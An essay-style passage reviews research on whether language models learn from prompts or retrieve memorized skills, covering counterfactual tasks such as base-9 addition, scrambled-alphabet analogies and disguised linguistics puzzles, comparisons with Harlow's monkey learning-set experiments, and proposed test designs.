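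They describe the models' strategy as unlike retrieval, but they mean retrieval of answers. If a model learned from textbooks and code how to find slopes, it acquired that skill in training, and prompting it to use the skill is task retrieval. Their result, though evidence against memorized answers, therefore fits well with memorized skills.

A search that finds no copy of a test item can't rule out prior learning. Searches miss a good deal even when a copy exists. Banaei and colleagues looked for matching passages of at least 40 words, which would not catch a paraphrase, and Ruis and colleagues found that influential documents often gave a factual answer in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese. Even a perfect search couldn't rule out prior learning, because a model can learn a skill from many documents. For example, it can learn subtraction and multiplication without ever seeing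 (7 − 4) × 7. Some researchers therefore write tasks that are meant to be absent from training, such as invented languages.

### Removing the instruction tuning

Another approach is to compare the same kind of model with and without its later training. The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This raised the worry that the next, larger model might unexpectedly have a dangerous ability.

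In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argued that emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. Many models with these abilities can do a task even with no examples in the prompt. The researchers attributed this to instruction tuning, which the models have usually had. On their account, this further training lets a model use its in-context ability without being shown examples.

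To test this, Lu and colleagues had to take away both the examples and the tuning. Their experiments covered 22 tasks and four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon), according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Without examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can recall, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words, which requires knowledge of language. Niu and colleagues report that the study also found that models that did well when given examples generalized better to new tasks after instruction tuning.

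But an untuned model may fail without examples simply because it continues text, and a bare question could reasonably be followed by another question. Reynolds and McDonell found that a better prompt layout could improve GPT-3's translations as much as ten examples did. The untuned models may likewise have had abilities that the procedure didn't bring out.

A few examples cannot have taught a model how people behave in social situations, just as GPT-3's demonstrations did not teach it trivia. Lu and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that examples and tuning make abilities usable, but not that models learn those abilities from the prompt.

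### Is a skill safer if it needs a prompt?

The University of Bath's press release about the study, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), went much further, stating that language models cannot acquire new skills without explicit instruction and so remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, said it would be premature to regulate AI because of perceived existential threats. Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, was more careful, saying "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". She said the evidence did not support claims that complex thinking skills linked to specific threats emerge.

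In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, one commenter thought the result, if correct, was a reason for more concern. The commenter argued that abilities brought out by prompts are easier to reach, that people may discover many more by experimenting, and that AI systems could prompt themselves and each other. One of the paper's authors replied that the study was about hidden abilities to plan and reason independently of what a prompt requires. The commenter agreed that models would not "wake up on their own".

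The two sides agreed on more than the press release suggests. They disagreed about whether a skill that needs a prompt is safe. I think the commenter was right that it isn't, because many people and programs write prompts, and some will ask for harmful things. Knowing that models are getting better at using prompts isn't enough to predict which harmful tasks they will be able to do next year, although gradual improvement in in-context learning would be easier to forecast than a sudden jump. Later work by Niu and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, found gradual improvement on complex tasks.

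The press release also predicted that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Berti and colleagues question whether the findings still apply, citing newer models' high scores on mathematics and science tests. Those scores can't show where the abilities came from, and some of the tests are old enough that contamination is a concern. Results in mathematics from 2026 avoid the contamination problem.

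### Problems that nobody had solved

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart, among n points in a plane, grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

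Neither model can have memorized its answer, because no answer existed. This rules out memorization more reliably than a release date or a search does, and the new problems can't have been too hard for the models, since the models solved them. The training data probably also favored the wrong answer, because people writing about an open conjecture usually state what mathematicians expect to be true.

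The models may still have learned the methods in training, since they had presumably read a vast number of proofs, and a new proof can combine familiar techniques in a new way. Ruis and colleagues found the same thing on a much smaller scale, when models applied a known procedure to new numbers. If this counts as retrieving skills, then retrieval is enough for problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Even someone who knew the training data well probably couldn't list in advance what a model can do.

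The models started with a problem and no solved examples, so whatever they used came from their weights and their own reasoning. These results are therefore not evidence of learning from demonstrations. They do show that the Bath press release was wrong about complex reasoning, but they are consistent with the narrower claim that models don't plan or reason independently of their prompts, since people had asked these models to work on mathematics.

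## What does failure on an altered version of a familiar task show?

Few tasks are like open conjectures, where we can be sure nobody has written down the answer. For ordinary tasks, researchers can make memorized answers useless by changing one convention, which turns the task into a counterfactual task. For example, a model can't rely on memorized base-10 sums to add in base 9, but if it knows how addition works, it only has to carry at nine instead of ten.

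Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 families of such tasks. They treat a task as a function of two things:

output = f(input, world)

The "world" is the set of background conditions people normally leave unstated. For an addition problem, the input is a pair of numbers and the world includes the base. Most tests vary the input and keep the world fixed, but Wu and colleagues changed the world. They asked models to run programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0, to judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places, and to find chords on a retuned guitar. The altered conditions had to be much rarer in the training data than the usual ones, but they could still appear there, as base 9 does in textbooks.

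A model could fail such a task just because it ignored the instruction about the new convention. Wu and colleagues therefore added comprehension checks, which are easier questions whose answers depend on the same change. For addition, they asked which whole number follows a given one. The number after 28 is 29 in base 10 but 30 in base 9, which has no digit 9.

### Adding in base 9

The procedure for adding 27 + 35 is the same in base 10 and base 9, except for the number at which you carry. In both, 7 + 5 is twelve. In base 10, you write 2 and carry 1, and the answer is 62. In base 9, the left-hand digit counts nines. Twelve is one nine and three ones, so you write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 63.

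GPT-4, told to reason step by step, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues also tried putting worked examples in the prompt:

| Base | Comprehension check | No examples | 1 example | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 25.7% | 86.9% |
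| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 49.1% | 88.7% |

The best evidence that training mattered is the difference between bases 8 and 9. Adding in base 9 is no harder than adding in base 8, and 9 is closer to 10, but base 8 is more common because programmers use it. GPT-4 did much better in base 8, and the difference was even larger when it answered without writing out steps (82.3% in base 8 against 23.4% in base 9). Familiarity explains this better than difficulty. But this difference doesn't show whether GPT-4 had stored answers in base 8 or had practiced the procedure more.

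Wu and colleagues also see a sign of memorization in longer sums. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 fell only to 83.4%, while in base 9 it fell to 14.6%. They reason that a longer sum makes little difference to a model that has memorized the answers. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 can hardly have memorized their sums. An unreliable procedure would also produce the steep fall in base 9. If GPT-4 got each column right 62% of the time, it would get about 39% of two-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums right, which is very close to what happened. (In the other unusual bases accuracy fell faster than this calculation predicts.)

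The last column is the most relevant to learning from a prompt. Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's score in base 9 by 50 points with no change to its weights. Wu and colleagues emphasize that a gap remained and that the improvement was leveling off. But the 16 examples can't have supplied the answers, because there are 5,184 possible two-digit sums in base 9. Either GPT-4 learned from them how to carry at nine, or they helped it use a procedure it already had. In both cases, it could do better than its original score of 38.6% suggested. However, a single example lowered its scores in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits.

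The size of the drop varied a lot between tasks. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% on logic problems with premises that contradicted common sense. It fell from 87.8% to 53.6% on judging whether chess openings were legal, where chance is 50%. GPT-4 still passed every comprehension check on the chess task.

### Letter strings in a new alphabet

The base-9 prompts without examples told the model what had changed. Letter-string analogies also require the solver to infer a rule, from just one example:

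a b c d → a b c e

i j k l → ?

Most people answer "i j k m", because the example replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised these problems to study how people make analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a large set of such problems to a late version of GPT-3 and to 57 students. Some problems added complications, such as doubled letters or a reversed order. GPT-3 did better than the average student, mainly because of its scores on the simplest problems. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 could solve a broad range of analogies without having trained on them.

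Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that web pages discuss letter-string problems, so GPT-3 might have seen similar ones. They put the alphabet in a random order and included it in the prompt:

First half: x y l k w b f z t n j r q

Second half: a h v g m u o p d i c s e

With this alphabet, the problem above becomes:

x y l k → x y l w

t n j r → ?

In this alphabet w comes after k, so the rule is the same as before. The letter after r is q, so the answer is "t n j q". A solver who reverted to the ordinary alphabet would answer "t n j s".

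Hodel and West's main test also used steps of two letters instead of one. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of problem. It still did well on the other two, which only required removing a repeated letter or rearranging the letters given. The 121 students who took the test did about as well as on the original problems. The larger step also lowered GPT-3's scores on most types in the ordinary alphabet, so the new alphabet was not its only difficulty.

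Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the two changes apart. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested about 260 people as well as three models. These are the averages over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

| Problems | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
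|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complications | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| Three complications (no symbol alphabets) | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people's scores stayed about the same whichever alphabet they used, while the models' scores fell with altered alphabets, most of all with symbols. On the hardest problems, neither people's nor models' scores fell much, but they were low to begin with.

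### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the new alphabet tests something besides analogy. They argued that the solver has to work out two letters' positions in an unfamiliar list to see how they are related, and that language models are known to count badly. They therefore gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

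In one problem the example was q a h v → q a h m. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions in the scrambled alphabet, found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17, and correctly moved the last letter of the new string two places too. Nobody had told it to use code for this. With code, it solved 70 of 120 problems, about as well as the people Webb and colleagues tested, and without code it did much worse. With code, it did equally well on a second scrambled alphabet that Hodel and West had not published, so it was not recalling their problems.

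Its mistakes also fit the counting explanation. It failed 9 of 10 problems that required extending a sequence by a step of two. In these, it didn't use code to measure the step in the example and wrongly assumed a step of one.

Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting. A solver can see that q comes after r without knowing that r is the twelfth letter, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time they asked. They are right that steps of one don't require counting. But naming the next letter when asked is easier than noticing, unprompted, that two letters in an example are neighbors, so GPT-4 could pass their check and still have trouble with positions.

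A bigger problem is that Webb and colleagues changed more than access to code. They told GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, whereas GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning. The written reasoning may have produced much of the improvement, and a third condition with reasoning but no code would have shown how much. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could infer and apply the rule in an unfamiliar alphabet, but weaker evidence that difficulty with counting caused its failures without code.

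Some of the errors came from applying a different rule that also fit the example. In one problem, the example turned x k l y w into x y l k w, and the solver had to do the same to h r q a j. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the new alphabetical order, which gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, and that gives h a q r j. Of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code, 23 followed an alternative rule like this. By Webb and colleagues' count, 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data did too. One example rarely settles which rule is intended, so scoring against a single correct answer will count some good inferences as mistakes.

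### Competence and performance

Failure on an altered task is harder to interpret than success because it has more possible causes. The model may lack the rule, or it may have the rule but be unable to use it in this test. Success weakens the hypothesis that the model memorized the answers, but the model may still have learned the method in training, as it could have for base 9, or found a shortcut, as models may have with reviews written in a fixed word code.

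Linguists since Noam Chomsky have called this the distinction between competence, what someone can do in principle, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired makes grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. In Ying and colleagues' summary, he argues that a difference in scores may come from how experimenters gave each side the test. They also cite work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showing that the incidental demands of a task can hide what a language model is able to do.

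Similarly, dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward, but its container had distracted them. Voudouris and colleagues note that the later evidence for the ability came from several independent measures. Researchers found other tests that dogs could pass, rather than just declaring the first one unfair.

For language models, the separate obstacles include counting, the way text divides into tokens, and strong habits. Wu and colleagues describe how even a skilled musician, asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key, might out of habit recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it. The extra step makes mistakes more likely, even though the musician knows both the tune and how to transpose.

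A defender of the models can always suggest another obstacle, just as someone applying Morgan's canon can always fall back on memory. To be worth taking seriously, the suggestion has to make a prediction. If counting is the problem, taking away the need to count should restore performance, and adding it to a normal task should lower performance there too. GPT-3's trouble with steps of two in the ordinary alphabet fits the second prediction. (It also fits the memory hypothesis, since problems with larger steps are probably rarer online.)

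Lewis and Mitchell found a failure that difficulty with counting can't easily explain. Webb and colleagues had invented digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with the last cell blank. A simple one has the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 blank. When Lewis and Mitchell put the blank in a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, although it had correctly said where the blank was in all nine positions of a simple matrix. People did slightly better on the altered version.

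GPT-4 probably didn't get its original score by recalling memorized answers, because Webb and colleagues had designed the matrices for their study. More likely, it did well because the blank was in the last cell, so the answer was the next piece of text, which is what pretraining teaches a model to predict. With the blank elsewhere, the model has to go back and fill a gap. If this explanation is right, GPT-4 depended on the format of the problem, and the failure shows that its skill was narrow but not that it had memorized anything.

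### How much do people lose?

Most of these drops are partial. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist. A model that scores 60% on an altered task may have a general procedure that works less reliably under unfamiliar conditions, or it may be able to solve only the items that resemble something it knows. The average score can't distinguish these possibilities, but the wrong answers might. If a model says that 27 + 35 is 62 in base 9, it has probably added in base 10. If it says 64 instead of the correct 63, it has more likely made a slip while following the right procedure.

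It also matters how much harder the change makes the task for everyone. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would do worse on their altered tasks under a time limit but not if they had plenty of time. They didn't test this. Where researchers have given both versions to people, we can subtract the human drop from the model's:

excess drop = (model's normal score − model's altered score) − (people's normal score − people's altered score)

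| Change | Model | Model's drop | People's drop | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank moved in digit matrices | GPT-4 | 33.3 | −5.6 | 38.9 |
| Digits replaced with symbols | GPT-4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Correct answer paraphrased in story analogies | GPT-4 | 13.9 | 8.5 | 5.4 |

All three rows come from Lewis and Mitchell, and the numbers are percentage points. Replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4, so it was not relying on familiar digits. However, Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out matrices in which the numbers rise or fall, which are harder than average, and this could have hidden a small drop. In the story task, the solver had to choose which of two stories had the same chain of causes as a third. Paraphrasing the correct story removed sentences that closely matched the third story. This lowered people's accuracy as well as GPT-4's, so both had apparently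 been using the same superficial clue. GPT-4 lost more, but its loss amounts to five answers out of 36, which is too few to conclude much.

If people's scores drop as much as a model's, the model's drop isn't evidence that it lacks something people have. Nobody concludes from people's 8.5-point drop that they can't understand analogies. But equal drops don't prove that people and models solve the problems the same way, and people may also rely partly on memory.

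### Linguistics puzzles in disguise

The tests so far used models from 2022 to 2024. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *LINGOLY-TOO*, rewriting 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations. The solver works out the grammar and translates new ones, so the puzzle resembles a prompt with demonstrations.

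A model that already knows a language can solve a puzzle about it without using the information provided. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 8% of the answers right, in some cases because it could already translate into Welsh. They therefore disguised each language by swapping its letters in up to six different ways.

Random swaps would have made some puzzles unsolvable. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, and -suz after o or u, because the vowels in each pair are pronounced similarly. Swaps can exchange one pair for another but have to keep each pair together, or the pattern disappears. Experts wrote rules for every puzzle to prevent this. Two former medalists checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the answers.

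The best models' scores fell from about 59% on the original puzzles to 48% on the disguised ones. GPT-5, which had the top score on the disguised puzzles, got 81% on the easiest level and 31% on the hardest. Averaged over all the models, the drop reached 59 points on a Japanese puzzle and 57 on an Italian one. At the harder levels, the drop was generally larger for languages with more speakers, which suggests that the models had been using what they knew of those languages. They had not just memorized the puzzles, because scores dropped by a similar amount on five puzzles the Olympiad had not yet published online.

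Swapping letters also changes how a word divides into tokens, which could make the text harder to process. Khouja and colleagues tested this by forcing one model to read the letters separately, and its scores did not improve. But that model solved less than 10% of even the original puzzles, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

They also measured how much the disguise affects people. In a randomized trial with 172 participants and six of the easier puzzles, those who got a disguised version scored 5.7 points lower. On the same six puzzles, reasoning models lost 5.8 points, and all models lost 8.6 on average. Reasoning models therefore showed almost no excess drop compared with people on easy puzzles. The hard puzzles have no such human comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 11-point drop across the full set comes from missing knowledge of the language and how much from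 the strange spelling.

Newer models can solve hard puzzles of this kind without having seen them. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues tested models on the problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad while these were still confidential. The official jury graded a selection of the solutions without knowing which model had written each one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70 needed for a gold medal, and would have come fourth among 255 contestants. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. The researchers did not disguise the languages, so these scores don't measure a gap between normal and altered versions. But the Olympiad's organizers choose languages with very little written material, and the researchers found that the models' knowledge of these languages didn't explain the results.

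The jury noticed that students usually found one compact set of rules for a whole problem, while models sometimes gave contradictory rules for the same feature in different questions. This may be partly because Sánchez and colleagues asked the models for a separate explanation with each question.

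## Do models become faster learners with practice?

Most tests of in-context learning give a model one task and measure how well it does. Another sign of learning is improvement from one task to the next. If an animal learns its hundredth problem faster than its first, although the problems have no answers in common, it has learned something about how to learn them. Psychologists call this ability a learning set, and the classic experiment on it is Harry Harlow's, from 1949.

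### Harlow's monkeys

Harlow showed a monkey two objects, one covering a piece of food and the other covering an empty well. The monkey moved one and got the food if it had chosen correctly. Harlow then presented the same two objects again, sometimes with their positions swapped, but always with the food under the same object. After a fixed number of trials, usually six, he brought out two new objects and the monkey had to start again.

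The monkeys worked through 344 such problems. Medin (1972) recounts in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* that they were right on 52% of second trials in the first 8 problems and on more than 90% in the last 112. They learned each pair gradually at first, but by the end nearly all the learning happened between the first trial and the second.

The second trial matters most because the first is a guess. A monkey can't know which of two new objects hides the food, so it will be right about half the time however experienced it is. After seeing the result, it can choose correctly by picking the same object again if it found food and the other one if it didn't. Accuracy on the second trial therefore measures how much the monkey learned from one result.

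Medin dismisses two uninteresting explanations. The monkeys can't have found a feature that all the correct objects shared, because a feature that went with food in one problem might not in the next. They also weren't just getting used to the apparatus, since they had usually already had plenty of practice moving objects for food.

### Does "win-stay, lose-shift" explain it away?

Harlow's student Marvin Levine described the successful strategy as "win-stay, lose-shift": choosing an object again if it was rewarded and dropping it if it wasn't. A sceptic could say that the monkeys had only picked up this one habit and were no better at learning than before.

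But the habit doesn't contain the answer to any problem, so a monkey that follows it still has to find out which object is rewarded each time. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) points out that even a version of Harlow's task with only two trials per problem, which is equivalent to a simple matching task, requires the learner to pick up something unpredictable in each problem. Win-stay, lose-shift is a procedure for learning from one trial, and the monkeys didn't use it reliably at the start, so describing their achievement this way doesn't diminish it.

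A more serious objection is that the animals may not have had a rule at all. *Learning set formation and conceptualization* (Thomas, 2012) suggests that an animal could associate one object in each new pair with food, and that practice makes it more efficient at forming these associations. Medin's theory is similar: with practice, monkeys come to expect food from objects in general, so they attend to the objects instead of to left and right, and a small difference in expectation is then enough for them to choose between the objects.

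The evidence that monkeys learn a general rule is mixed. Monkeys also learned to leave an object that had just been rewarded, or to return to one that hadn't, when experimenters rewarded them for doing so. Win-stay was the hardest of the four possible rules to learn, which is strange if a reward automatically strengthens the choice that led to it. But a monkey with a general rule should also do well when the same two objects keep exchanging roles, because win-stay, lose-shift works there too, and practice with new objects only partly helped monkeys with exchanged roles, or vice versa. Chimpanzees that had practiced with exchanged roles did well on new objects immediately, which is stronger evidence of a general rule.

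Learning can also speed up without the animal grasping what the problems have in common. Thomas and colleagues gave rats three scented balls, two of which smelled the same, and the odd one out was always correct. A rat that understood this rule would have been right on the first trial of each problem. The rats stayed at chance on first trials but averaged 76% correct on second trials over 60 problems.

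### Why researchers gave up the species rankings

Rats had previously looked like poor learners. *Learning to Learn* (Thomas, 2019) reports that the psychologist J. M. Warren proposed in 1965 to compare species by their second-trial scores. A rhesus monkey reached 85% after 400 problems, while a rat and a squirrel were at 60% after 1,800. A later chart covered 16 species, with a child at the top and a tree shrew at the bottom.

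In 1974, Warren withdrew the idea of ranking species by how much faster they learned with practice. The tests used objects that differed in appearance, and primates see color and detail better than most other mammals, so nobody could tell whether the other species learned slowly or had trouble seeing the differences. When researchers used smells instead, rats did about as well as chimpanzees. A ranking of language models would have the same weakness if one model's tokens represented the test strings better than another's did.

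### Three timescales

Practice can affect a language model on three timescales:

- **Within one problem**, the model can use the result of the first trial on the second. Its weights stay the same.
- **Across problems in one prompt**, it can use earlier problems to do better on later ones. Its weights still stay the same, but the earlier problems remain in the text.
- **Across training**, its weights change as it works through an enormous number of different texts or tasks.

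Harlow's monkeys practiced over many sessions, so their learning set probably resembles the third timescale more than the second. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites an experiment in which the correct choice kept reversing. Improvement from session to session depended on changes in the connections between neurons, while learning within a session depended on the neurons' ongoing activity.

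Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, reproduced this division of labor in a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. The researchers showed the network two images on a simulated screen and rewarded it for turning toward the correct one. During training, an algorithm adjusted the network's weights to increase its reward. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new images. It still learned which image led to a reward, so this learning must have taken place in the network's activity.

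*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes an earlier version of the experiment, which used 1,000 images for training and another 1,000 for testing. Networks that reached top performance always chose the rewarded image from the second trial of each problem onward, whether their first guess had been right or wrong. Even with the best design and settings, only 43% of training runs reached that level.

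The same work shows that a learned way of learning can be quite specialized. Some networks practiced on slot machines with related payouts, so one machine's results gave information about the others. These networks did very well on new machines of that kind, but when the payouts were unrelated, they did worse than networks without that experience.

Language models may acquire their ability to learn from prompts in the same way. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* defines in-context learning as an ability that a system learns across many training sequences. Developers can also train this ability deliberately. *MetaICL* (2021) tuned a language model on a large collection of tasks, each with examples, and found that the model then learned new tasks better from examples alone. So a language model that doesn't improve from problem to problem within a prompt may still have a learning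 set that it acquired before the test began.

### Practice within a prompt

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, tested whether a model improves from one learning problem to the next. They gave a late version of GPT-3 five problems in a row in a single prompt. In the first experiment, each problem was a "machine" that turned a number x into a number y by a noisy linear rule. The model predicted five values of y per machine and saw the correct value after each prediction. Its errors shrank both within each machine and from one machine to the next.

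However, these problems had more in common than Harlow's did. GPT-3 tended to predict that y would rise with x, so Coda-Forno and colleagues chose machines for which y fell, with slopes around −2. After two machines, the model predicted that the next one would behave the same way before seeing any data from it. This improved its first guess, which practice couldn't do for Harlow's monkeys. In Bayesian terms, the earlier machines had changed the model's prior, and a model can start from a better prior without learning any faster from each new example.

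Their second experiment was closer to Harlow's. The model visited five casinos with two slot machines each and made ten choices in each casino. The machines' names and payouts were random, so earlier casinos gave no clue about which machine was better in the next. GPT-3 still improved with practice, but less than in the first experiment. Moving on to later casinos had about a seventh of the effect of further trials within a casino, compared with more than two fifths for the linear rules. This suggests that much of the gain in the first experiment came from the similarity of the machines.

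Even the casino result came partly from more accurate predictions of the payouts. Before the first casino, GPT-3 predicted that a machine would pay 545 points on average. By the end it predicted about 6, when the true average was 0. But it also became more consistent in choosing whichever machine had paid better so far, which is more like what the monkeys learned.

On problems built from 42 real datasets, practice again helped mostly with the first guess, apparently because the model learned the range of the answers. GPT-4 showed the same pattern but did slightly worse than GPT-3.

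In *EvaLearn*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine newer models on sequences of seven related problems, such as sliding-tile puzzles of different sizes. After each answer, the model received feedback based on a marking scheme for that problem. Five models did better than when they solved each problem separately, and four did worse, though two changed by only 0.1 points. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 54.3% to 64.8%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 55.7% to 46.4%. Seven of the nine models improved at mathematics, but seven got worse at writing summaries.

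*EvaLearn* allows only one attempt at each problem, so a sequence of problems resembles a series of Harlow's first trials. Improvement over the sequence can show that practice made a model better at a type of problem, but not that the model learned each new problem faster. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning what the marking schemes rewarded.

### What would Harlow's test show in a language model?

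A version for language models could use two invented words for each problem. On each trial, the model picks one, the prompt records "correct" or "incorrect", and the two words come back in random order. After six trials, a new pair replaces them. The model would see perhaps a hundred problems in one prompt, and the experimenter would plot its second-trial accuracy against the number of problems seen so far.

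Evaluations should score choices after wins separately from choices after losses. A model that always repeats its first choice is right after every win and wrong after every loss, so it scores 50% overall and looks as if it were guessing. Trials after a loss are more informative because the model can't succeed on them by copying the word that came before "correct".

A second version would reverse the rewards. Each problem would have only two trials, and whichever word was correct on the first would be incorrect on the second. The right strategy is then win-shift, lose-stay, which monkeys can learn. The explanations predict different second-trial scores:

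| Explanation | Normal rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the feedback | 50% throughout | 50% throughout |
| It has a fixed win-stay, lose-shift habit | Near 100% from the first problem | Near 0% throughout |
| It selects a rule it already knows | Near 100% almost immediately | Low at first, then a sudden jump |
| It gets better at learning with practice | A gradual rise | A gradual rise |

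A model that scores near 100% on the first problem has no room to improve, so steady scores on later problems can't show whether practice would help. Such a model presumably acquired the strategy in training, and its training data may even have included descriptions of Harlow's work. Some models may still have room to improve. In the transitive-inference experiment by Rane and colleagues, GPT-4o needed three to five trials to learn each pair from similar feedback, though those pairs were harder to keep apart because they overlapped.

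Reversed rewards avoid the ceiling, because a model that starts with the usual strategy will score near zero at first. But a quick recovery would not prove that the model had learned a new way to learn, because it could be choosing between two stored rules. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the normal rule, and each rule predicts the outcome of a second trial with 95% probability. Each reversed problem then shifts the odds toward the reversed rule by a factor of 19. The normal rule still leads by about 5 to 1 after one problem, but the reversed rule leads by nearly 4 to 1 after two and by about 69 to 1 after three. Choosing between stored rules would therefore produce a jump within three problems. A gradual rise over dozens of problems, like the monkeys', would be harder to explain as retrieval.

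The other control is practice on an unrelated task in the same format. If the model's second-trial accuracy rises just as much after a hundred problems whose answer is always the longer word, then it was only getting used to the layout. Random feedback is a risky choice for this control because it can slow later learning. Squirrel monkeys that first had 3,000 trials with rewards half the time were slower to form a learning set afterward, perhaps because they had learned that their choices didn't matter. Comparing several kinds of practice would be safer than relying on one.

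### Models in a rat's maze

In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) gave 13 models text versions of nine standard rodent experiments, including mazes and a chamber with levers. The model is given a map made of text characters, chooses moves and receives rewards. The instructions are the same for every task and do not state the goal.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 86.7% of the time. Bugaud estimates that rodents succeed 78.9% of the time and measured a 38% success rate for random moves. In an eight-arm maze, which requires remembering which arms have been visited, Opus 4.7 succeeded every time and the best open model succeeded 10% of the time.

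These scores are weak evidence about learning to learn, because they average over all the trials and each task stands alone. The instructions also tell the model to repeat what brings a positive reward and change what brings a negative one, which is the win-stay, lose-shift strategy that Harlow's monkeys had to discover. In the water-maze task, the "hidden" platform is a visible symbol on the map. The comparison with rodents is also loose, because the rodent figures are estimates from published learning curves after several training sessions, and each model's score counts only the best of three display formats for each task.

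Two results would be surprising if the models were learning from rewards. In a separate test of a 7-billion-weight model, success fell from 57.0% to 26.7% when the prompt contained the last ten steps instead of only the last one, though the samples were small and the model could also keep short notes. In a task where a signal warns of a coming shock, most of the leading commercial models succeeded only 10% to 40% of the time, compared with 95% for an open model and 100% for a simple program that learns from rewards. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models were too cautious about acting early on.

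### When repetition hurts

Practice can also strengthen the wrong habit. If an experimenter hides a toy under box A several times and then, in full view, puts it under box B, infants younger than about a year often still reach for A. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error.

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, built a version for language models from multiple-choice questions with two options. In every example the correct answer was A, and in the final question it was B. They compared this with ordinary prompts in which the answers varied. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

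| Examples | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, always A | Common sense, ordinary | Common sense, always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 22% | 86% | 74% |
| 5 | 42% | 14% | 92% | 82% |
| 10 | 32% | 8% | 94% | 82% |
| 25 | 36% | 6% | 92% | 62% |

More repetition generally made the error worse. With 25 examples, the two larger models in the study lost 8.7% of their accuracy on average, compared with 20.8% for the two smaller ones. One small model, Qwen1.5 7B, improved on the mathematics questions, but it too lost accuracy when the options had other letters, such as E and F. Asking Llama 3 8B to explain its reasoning reduced the problem somewhat but did not remove it.

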